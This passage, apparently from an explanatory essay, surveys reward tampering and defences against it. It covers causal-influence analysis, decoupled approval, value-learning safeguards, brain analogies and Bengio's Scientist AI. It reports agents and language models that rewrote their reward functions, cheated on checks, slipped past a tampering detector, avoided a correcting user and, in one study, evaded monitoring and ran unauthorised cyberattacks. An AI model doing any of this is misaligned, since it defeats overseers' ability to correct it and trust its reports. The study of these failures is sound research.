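| Frozen reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes for its training data, but not always for what it reads | Yes, unless developers chose it for its effects |
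| Reward model retrained on the policy's outputs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless developers choose new versions for their effects |
| Answer checker run in the policy's workspace | Untrained, but written to be correct | No | No | Yes, unless developers chose it for its effects |
| Model that judges itself | No | No | No | No, if training also rewards its judgments |

An ordinary critic learns only from the situations the policy brings about and the rewards received in them. If the policy finds a way to interfere with the reward sensor, the critic will correctly learn that interference increases reward. The critic can also easily lose its consequence-invariance. For example, a developer who runs the training twenty times and keeps the run with the highest reward has selected a critic partly for its effects on the policy.

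A frozen reward model learned from comparisons that people made before the policy's training began, so the policy can't corrupt them. The policy still writes the response that the reward model scores, as it is supposed to, but that response may include evidence as well as an answer. If a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed and the reward model has no other information about the tests, the policy controls the evidence on which its score depends.

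Retraining the reward model corrects some of the errors that freezing would preserve, since people can label the molasses loaf once the policy has started making it. But it also means the policy's behaviour shapes the training data. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

The answer checker may be a good program, but it isn't protected, because a policy that can write files in the same workspace can edit the checker or the tests it reads. Running the checker on a separate machine, and copying over only the finished answer, would restore write protection and keep the tests out of the policy's reach.

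When a model judges its own answers, every update intended to improve the answers also changes the judge, because both use the same weights. The update may make the judge more lenient even if training never directly rewards leniency. A developer can avoid this by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, which puts the system in the table's second row.

### The brain as a two-level learner

Byrnes argues that real brains avoid Ned's problem because the main reward signal doesn't train the whole brain. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, so it has a separate objective. He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate reward, are "more-or-less locked down" and don't learn. If reward trained these regions, they could simply learn to calculate higher rewards.

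In *Two subsystems*, an earlier part of his series, Byrnes calls these regions the Steering Subsystem and says they make up less than 10 percent of the brain. The rest, including the cortex, is the Learning Subsystem. Its outputs start random and become useful through learning within a lifetime, guided partly by reward signals from the Steering Subsystem.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the same two names to explain a pattern in recent maps of brain cells. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex repeats a smaller set of types many times. Chen and Macosko suggest that a long list of innate rules needs many kinds of specialised cells, whereas a general learning system can grow by copying the same units. This fits Byrnes's division, but a region could have many specialised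 cells and still learn.

The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory circuits. A mouse's brainstem, for example, can detect an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and make the mouse run. Byrnes explains that the genome couldn't connect this response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a bird. Having separate circuits also partly protects the subsystem's inputs. If Ned's cortex stopped recognising spiders, a separate detector in his brainstem could still trigger a reaction.

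Ned would still control his eyelids, though, and people routinely feed their own reward circuits misleading inputs. Chen and Macosko give processed sugar and addictive drugs as examples of new stimuli that exploit innate drives. Consequence-invariance also fails over a longer period, because evolution selected these circuits for what their signals led animals to do.

A locked evaluator also can't make full use of what the rest of the brain knows. Byrnes describes standing at a narrow footbridge over a ravine. He knows the bridge is safe, but his brainstem reacts to the drop, and he turns back.

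The claim that the reward-calculating regions don't learn is probably too strong. Chen and Macosko report that the strengths of innate drives change with puberty, body fat and social dominance, but they compare these changes to updating variables in a program and contrast them with the gradual weight changes in the cortex. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* (2024) lists more direct evidence. Cells in the lateral hypothalamus change their responses as an animal learns that a signal predicts food, and a hypothalamic area involved in aggression responds more strongly after repeated fights.

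The lateral hypothalamus also helps other regions learn. According to *The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia*, a 2021 review, switching off one group of neurons there weakens learning about cues that predict reward and strengthens learning about neutral ones. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a 2025 review, also describes the region as vital to associative learning. A fixed region could do this by only sending signals, so this is weaker evidence against Byrnes than the changes after fights, where the animal's own behaviour altered the circuit. The brain's write protection looks partial, but none of these findings shows reward training the hypothalamus to produce more reward, which is the failure he is concerned about.

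The brain may also have a critic. According to the most influential account of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal, its release serves as the δ of temporal-difference learning and updates value estimates in a region called the striatum. But dopamine often ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which fits this account badly because δ should then be close to zero.

A dual-process model from 2026 explains the ramps by giving the brain two sets of values. Cached values are stored estimates that change slowly. Inferred values come from a model of the world, such as a map that shows how far away the food is, and change quickly. The error signal is

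δ = r + γ[kV_inferred(s′) + (1 − k)V_cached(s′)] − V_cached(s),

where k sets the weight on the inferred value and is 0.5 in the simulations. The inferred value helps set the target, but only the cached value is subtracted, because that is the estimate the brain needs to correct.

Suppose food is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the cached values are still zero. δ then rises from 0.33 to 0.36 to 0.41 as a rat goes from three steps away from the food to two to one. This ramp disappears once the cached values catch up. In experiments, mice running along a straight track showed ramps that faded with long training and returned when the rewards changed. In simulations, this arrangement learned the correct cached values faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning.

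If the model is right, the brain has an extra level, in which a fast predictor trains a slow critic. This gives some support to the idea that animals learn to act with help from a predictor, but much weaker support to the idea that the predictor is protected, because the model doesn't require a barrier between the predictor and reward.

Neuroscientists also disagree about the framework the model builds on. In the Transmitter essay *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, a researcher whose laboratory has proposed a rival theory objects that supporters explain different experiments with different versions of the prediction-error account. Because the versions rely on different mechanisms, no single result can count against all of them. The dual-process model could be proved wrong, though, because it predicts that silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons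 would abolish the ramps.

In the rival theory, the brain searches memory for a likely cause only after a meaningful event. Someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant, for example, traces the sickness to the restaurant and avoids it afterwards. Even without a running estimate of future reward, the brain would still need an evaluator to decide which events are meaningful.

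## Stopping the policy from tampering with its own feedback

Write protection and input protection are defences against reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by altering the process that produces it instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) doubt that such barriers will hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

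An agent can tamper with its feedback by changing the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or by feeding that program false information. A self-driving car would do the first if it edited the code that scores its trips, and the second if it exploited a GPS fault that made it appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues classify corrupting the human feedback that trains a reward function as changing the function, although the protection that fails is input protection.

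### When tampering pays

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for each action, each state of the world, each version of the reward function and each reward, with an arrow wherever one of these can directly affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. An ordinary learner has two such chains to its next reward:

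- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

An agent can earn reward by changing the state of the world, as the task intends, or by tampering with the reward function. In a causal diagram, each of these routes is a chain of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The agent has no reason to influence a variable that is on no such chain. Even when a variable is on one, the agent may have no reason to influence it, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

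Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. On each step the agent receives

(diamond value × diamonds in the goal) + (rock value × rocks in the goal).

The two values start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them. The grid also has two tiles that flip the values when the agent steps on them.

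Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and delivers the diamond earns 1 per step. An agent that uses the tiles to set both values to +1 and then delivers everything earns 3 per step, although the user would value the result at 1 − 2 = −1. Over a long enough episode, tampering maximises the reward.

### Removing the reason to tamper

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy while designing programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, even if that function may later change. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the grid, two rocks are worth 2 per step under the agent's current reward function, and two rocks plus a diamond are worth only 1, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond's value.

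The agent's goal can still change during a task. If the user corrects the values halfway through, the agent will start removing the rocks it has just delivered. The design therefore has two versions, one in which the agent plans for such changes and one in which it does not.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function will avoid the user, because after the visit it would gather diamonds, which its current function scores at −1. It also avoids the tiles and gathers rocks. This agent never rewrites its reward function, but it resists correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

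The other version plans as if it would pursue its current goal for the rest of the episode, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid the user or the tiles. When its route passes the user, the user corrects the values and the agent gathers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

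Both versions need the reward to depend only on the world, not on the form of the reward function. The version that plans for changes also needs the function to carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Neither version gives the agent a reason to find out what the user wants, but *direct learning* does. The agent treats the user's real goal as a hidden fact and everything the user provides as evidence about it. The agent can't change that fact, and faking the evidence would only mislead the agent, so in the grid it goes to the user as soon as possible.

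The user's behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence of the true reward. The agent never observes that reward, so it can't learn how the two are related, and the designer has to specify the relationship by hand. If the designer assumes that users act more or less rationally, the agent may misread data that it has itself corrupted. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent with a strong incentive to learn about the reward may also use unwelcome methods, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

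A *counterfactual reward function* avoids the hand-written specification. The agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that function. Nothing the agent does can change the imagined case, so it can't gain by manipulating the user. The method requires an accurate causal model of how the user would have reacted. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

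### Rewarding what the agent believes

All of these agents could still fool their own sensors. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent with a good predictive model keeps track of where the real diamonds are, because it may see them again once the pictures come off. Its beliefs stay accurate while the camera image is false, so the pictures don't increase its reward.

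This makes the reward depend on how the predictive model represents its beliefs. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and kept the same reward function, the function would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes therefore has a reason to preserve its current model, even if further training would improve it, while an agent that ignores them has no reason to influence the model.

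Belief-based rewards also require a reward function that can interpret the beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. If the agent's observations never distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one, training a model to predict those observations does not push it to represent the difference.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a reward function with access to the agent's whole history can prevent input tampering if some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that one policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

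### When other people can read the reward function

These results assume that the reward function and the predictive model are private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. For direct learning, the user's data must also be private. If other people can read the reward function and respond to it, the agent may have a reason to change it.

Suppose a purchasing agent's reward function counts only the money it saves, and a flour supplier can read that function. The supplier offers a discount worth 50 to any buyer whose function gives some weight to the supplier's profit. If the agent changed its function to qualify, its later choices would cost it 20. An agent that judges the future by its current function will make the change, because it still gains 50 − 20 = 30. An agent that ignores the effect on its later choices will value the change at 50.

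Oversight can break the assumption too. If developers inspect reward functions and shut down any agent whose function looks wrong, the agent has a reason to make its function look right. A predictive model that others can read creates the same problem, because the agent can gain by changing the model to influence those readers. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet their assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

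### Scoring an action other than the one taken

Everitt and colleagues describe what an agent should maximise and leave practical training methods largely to later work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a training method in which a supervisor gives each proposed action an approval score that accounts for its long-term effects, so the policy only has to maximise the next score.

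At each step, the policy draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor to score the other, k. The update uses only k:

change in θ = α × (score received) × ∇ log π(k)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size, π(k) is the probability the policy gives to k, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely.

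Let δ(k) be the supervisor's true approval of k, and suppose that tampering adds an amount C to whatever score arrives. C depends on the action taken, a, but not on k. Leaving out the step size, the expected update is

E[(δ(k) + C) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[C] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The last term is a simple product because a and k are independent. Its second factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k)] = Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

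The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The corruption therefore cancels out of the average update for the same reason the baseline did in REINFORCE, leaving the update that uncorrupted scores would have given.

Suppose the policy works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any score. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it makes tampering more likely. At these odds, training adds half the score to the parameter after tampering and subtracts half the score after work.

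In ordinary training, the supervisor scores the action the policy takes. Tampering receives a score of 10 and gives an update of +5, while work receives a score of 1 and gives an update of −0.5. The average update is +2.25, so the policy learns to tamper.

Decoupled training has four equally likely cases. The last column shows what happens if tampering raises only the score for tampering itself.

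| Action taken | Action scored | Score if tampering raises every score | Update | Update if tampering raises only its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 | +5 |
| **Average** | | | **−0.25** | **+1** |

When tampering raises every score equally, the average update is −0.25 and the policy learns to work. Learning is slow, though, because the corruption still adds noise. A typical update differs from the average by about 3.7, which is 15 times the size of the average.

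The method can fail when the corruption depends on which action the supervisor is scoring. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, which would raise the score for persuasion but not the scores for other actions. In the table's last column, this kind of corruption makes the average update +1, towards tampering.

If p is the current probability of tampering, the average update in this case is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 10 percent. A policy that seldom tampers will therefore learn to tamper even less, because it rarely tampers on the same step that it asks about tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this makes their method more robust than their proof shows. The proof assumes equal corruption, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. If tampering replaced every score with the same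 constant, no method could learn from the scores.

Drawing the two actions independently at each step isn't enough for every algorithm. Uesato and colleagues also built a version of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. When the policy tampers more often, it also requests scores for tampering more often, so inflated scores build up in the estimate for tampering. They corrected for this by giving more weight to scores for actions that the policy rarely requests scores for. On a two-action problem with the same approvals and the same bonus of 10, the corrected version mostly favoured the right action in 98 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent without the correction and zero with ordinary approval training.

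### Tampering in a simulated room

Uesato and colleagues then tested the methods in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The agent receives its feedback through two blocks, whose distance apart encodes the score. It can push or throw these blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
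|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, so its rate serves as a baseline. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

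Decoupling was responsible for only part of the improvement. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from ordinary rewards to approval cut tampering from 78 to 26 percent, and decoupling cut it further to 12 percent. An agent that maximises only its next score has no reason to walk over to the blocks, but the ordinary approval agents still tampered when their normal route took them past the blocks.

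The approval scores in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would find the job harder, because decoupling requires judging actions the agent never takes. The results are also averages of only two training runs per method.

The detector made things worse, although it had caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent beforehand. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that exploit faulty rewards. Penalties stopped the exploits that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the ones it missed.

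### Choosing which experiences to learn from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned Schmidhuber's idea of judging the future by present values into a working training method. The learner keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. It treats each new experience as a possible change to itself:

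1. The learner acts and receives a reward. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, it stores the experience as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of steps. One copy learns from the new experience and the other doesn't.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value function.
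4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the learner stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward model's prediction and Q is the value function's estimate for the time after step n.

In one test, an agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom of the grid added 5 to the reward. To keep collecting this bonus, the agent had to move the box down. A copy of the agent that trained on the bonus learned to do this. The current reward model had learned from data without the bonus, so it gave that copy a low score and the learner discarded the experience. When the researchers moved the bonus to a place where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, the learner accepted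 every experience.

The long forecast is essential. Comparing the policy just before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent the problem, because by the time the policy's behaviour changed, the reward model and value function had already learned to favour the bonus.

The method limits how much harm each accepted experience can do, and the limit depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose they are always within 3 points of the true returns. If both copies score 40, the learner accepts the experience, although the true return could be 43 without it and 37 with it. A single accepted experience can therefore make the forecast policy worse by at most 6 points, twice the maximum scoring error. Small losses from many accepted experiences could still add up.

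Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid tasks, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robots. Ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, but the new method performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. Training the robots with the new method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The learner needs some initial data without tampering, or it behaves like an ordinary learner. For the grid tasks, the researchers collected this data in versions of the environment where tampering was impossible. For the robots, random movements were enough, because these were unlikely to trigger the faulty rewards.

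Most of the tests also ran the forecasts on the real simulator, which a learner outside a simulation wouldn't have. In one task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method worked there only because the researchers supplied a world model that the bucket didn't affect. That model in effect provided the accurate beliefs that Hibbard's remedy depends on.

A much simpler defence often worked as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the policy learn from its predictions, without checking any experiences. This defence matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where the shortest route crosses a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The initial data always included a supervisor, and the frozen model made errors once the supervisor was sometimes absent.

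Judging each experience by present values can also preserve mistakes. If the initial reward model rewarded rocks and a user then started to reward diamonds, the method could discard the correction for the same reason that it discards tampering. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences. The method also can't prevent unwanted behaviour that the reward model already rewards.

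### Would a trained agent seek its reward?

Byrnes points out that a perfectly accurate value function would favour hacking the reward system. *The technical alignment problem* presents this as half of a dilemma, because a value function that predicts reward imperfectly fails at its intended job, and the agent may pursue something other than what the reward function favours.

He resolves the dilemma by dropping accuracy as the standard for updates. An update that makes the value function rate hacking more highly is bad even if it improves the predictions, and designers need to find a way to block it. Opryshko and colleagues' method blocks such updates in small tasks, but only by preventing the reward model from learning how much reward the hack actually yields.

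Byrnes writes about future systems that learn as the brain does, and he doesn't claim to know how to block the update in such systems. He expects such a system to be too incompetent at first to manipulate its own training. Once it is capable of manipulation, it will have to agree with how its designers are changing its goals. He calls the transition between these stages "terrifying" and considers it unrealistic to make manipulation impossible for a highly capable system.

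Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally won't make reward their main goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. The agent may later learn that a button controls its reward, but it has never received reward for thinking about the button, so it has no particular motive to press it.

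Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising its reward, but only if it explores its options thoroughly. In Turner's comparison, a learner that met the theorems' conditions would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, whereas a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted. He adds that an agent that cares about clean rooms would avoid the button, because pressing it would make the agent care about the button instead.

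The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of agents. Byrnes's agent makes plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value, so it can select a hack it has never tried. Turner's argument covers policies trained directly on the results of their own actions. Even for those policies, the argument doesn't rule out tampering that they discover by accident. The apple-collecting agent didn't need to want reward to learn to move the blocks, because moving them raised the score and training reinforced the movement. Turner accepts this risk and recommends keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

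His argument also doesn't rule out another kind of tampering. His colleague Quintin Pope says that an agent with settled values would probably still try to control the button, to stop anyone from changing those values. The agent that avoids the user in the grid does much the same thing.

### Evidence from language models

Turner didn't analyse language models, which already know a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model can tamper most easily when it grades itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) shows that if the model's own grade is its reward, giving itself full marks always yields a higher reward than grading imperfect work honestly.

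In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that this happened in less than 1 percent of trials and that further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. It also points out that the task sequence was artificial and might not arise in normal training.

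More recent evidence comes from models closer to those in everyday use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites reports that several leading models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned unprompted about what their grader would reward. A model can reason this way without tampering, but it has at least started to consider the reward process, which Turner's rubbish-collecting agent had no reason to do.

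The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often finished models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover any way of passing a check without doing the task, including exploiting a checker that the model leaves intact, so they are not rates of tampering.

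Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) is the most direct test of whether training can produce a reward-seeker. Researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring. It pursued reward within the current task, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond it or tried to preserve itself.

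Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model refused ordinary harmful requests about as reliably as the standard version, but complied when the researchers told it that they would grade its work and placed a visible grader in its environment. This result is consistent with Turner's view that reward never becomes the main goal without a specific cause, since the researchers deliberately supplied one. But it also shows that heavy training on tasks that allow cheating can be such a cause, and that a safety test without a visible grader could miss the problem.

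## Predictors trained to have no stake in outcomes

A policy with no reason to tamper still needs a trustworthy predictor to learn from, and a predictor can acquire its own goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the Montreal non-profit LawZero, has proposed a design called Scientist AI to prevent this. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues published the design in the summer of 2026, with a mathematical argument for its safety.

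In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry about "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and then learns to give answers that people approve of. Either stage could teach it goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means to act. Their design pursues intelligence and limits the other two.

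### From claims to probabilities

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model, but in a different form. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems would enter the dataset as facts. Everything else would enter as a claim with a source and a date. For example, if a manufacturer advertises a product as safe, the record would be "the manufacturer stated on 3 March that this product is safe", which is true even if the product is dangerous.

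The predictor must then explain why the manufacturer made the statement. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible causes in plain language, and the design requires these to include "this product is safe". The predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the claim itself, even though nobody has labelled it true or false.

Suppose 70 percent of such products are safe. The manufacturer would call its product safe 99 percent of the time if it was and 90 percent of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule,

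P(safe | claim) = (0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72.

The advertisement barely changes the estimate. An independent laboratory might call a safe product safe 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 10 percent of the time. The same claim from that laboratory would raise the probability that the product is safe from 0.70 to 0.95.

The predictor, Q, is supposed to approximate this calculation for any question it can read. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

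Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of a statement y in a context x, given a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records. The prior P₀ is the starting point before any data, and it favours simpler accounts of the world. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly, so training instead lowers an objective J(Q) that reaches zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. On a hard question, the Explainer can suggest several lines of reasoning, and the system averages the probabilities that Q gives them.

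Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because only the prior, the data and the model determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues specify what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also assume that the network will interpret factual sentences as intended in subjects such as history and psychology, where almost every record is a claim. A network could instead learn to treat "this product is safe" as "a well-informed person would call this product safe". The two interpretations would usually give the same answer, but the second would bring back the imitation that the design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim.

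### Where the agency goes

Q only returns probabilities. Separate code, called the scaffold, queries Q and uses the results to choose what to do. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. Q estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people have set. Developers can read and audit the scaffold's rules. A scaffold may also get proposals from an untrusted AI agent, in which case the whole system is an agent even if Q isn't.

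Q also checks its own answers before the scaffold releases them. Let H be an event that the designers have marked as harmful. The check, called the guardrail, calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it),

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30 percent. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, Δ would be about 3.7, and the scaffold would return no prediction.

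Small risks can add up across many answers. With α = 0.1, the scaffold could release 100 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm. If these effects add, the odds rise by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 0.8 percent. The safety argument therefore needs a separate assumption that the whole deployment stays within an overall limit, A_safe, even with a perfect predictor.

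### Predicting effects without training for them

LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also forecasts the results. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. If training rewarded him for forecasts that came true, it would reward him for throwing the match. Scientist AI's training instead scores Q on a fixed set of past records, which Q's answers can't change.

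The restriction also applies to developers choosing between saved versions of Q. If more of one version's forecasts came true after release because traders acted on them, the developers can't prefer it for that reason. They may only add the traders' behaviour to a larger dataset for a later training run.

Q can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to arrange this, with an objective in two parts:

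J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past covers the data and what caused them, Q_future covers what happens later, and sg is a stop-gradient. Q learns how the world works from the past and uses that to predict the future. The stop-gradient prevents a loss on those predictions from changing Q_past. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this arrangement satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

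That definition uses the symmetry described earlier, in which a relabelling σ swaps futures that were equally likely beforehand. Every training step, as well as the objective, must ignore such swaps:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

Here ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that training moves from predictor Qₜ₋₁ to predictor Qₜ. Therefore, no training step can favour one of those futures over another. The rule applies to the training process, not to Q at every moment, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors.

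Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the symmetry can prevent, using a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves left or right. If Q publishes a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual chance. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To steer it to +10, Q would have to publish 75 percent both at +5 and at −5. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do that, because if it forecasts 75 percent at +5, it must forecast 25 percent at −5.

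But the same predictor could steer the marker to 0 by publishing 25 percent at +5 and 75 percent at −5. The symmetry prevents a preference between outcomes that mirror each other, but it does not prevent steering towards an outcome that has no equally likely mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### The safety bound

Even if training never pushes Q towards harm, it could produce a harmful predictor by accident. The main theorem limits the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering anything. It then groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss J, and uses two quantities:

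- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised predictors.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every training step t,

νₜ(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed this bound either. If at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

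The hard part is showing that the two quantities are small. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The case for a small R_shell is that the harms it covers require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies in total. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's errors usually have common causes. If one predictor in a thousand consistently underrated the harm done by gentle persuasion, those predictors might approve all 10,000 replies, and the share would be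 closer to 10^−3.

The case for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal that points towards danger. Dangerous predictors could still become more common if they happened to share some feature that training does favour, such as a good fit to the data. An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound on the dangerous share of each band:

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

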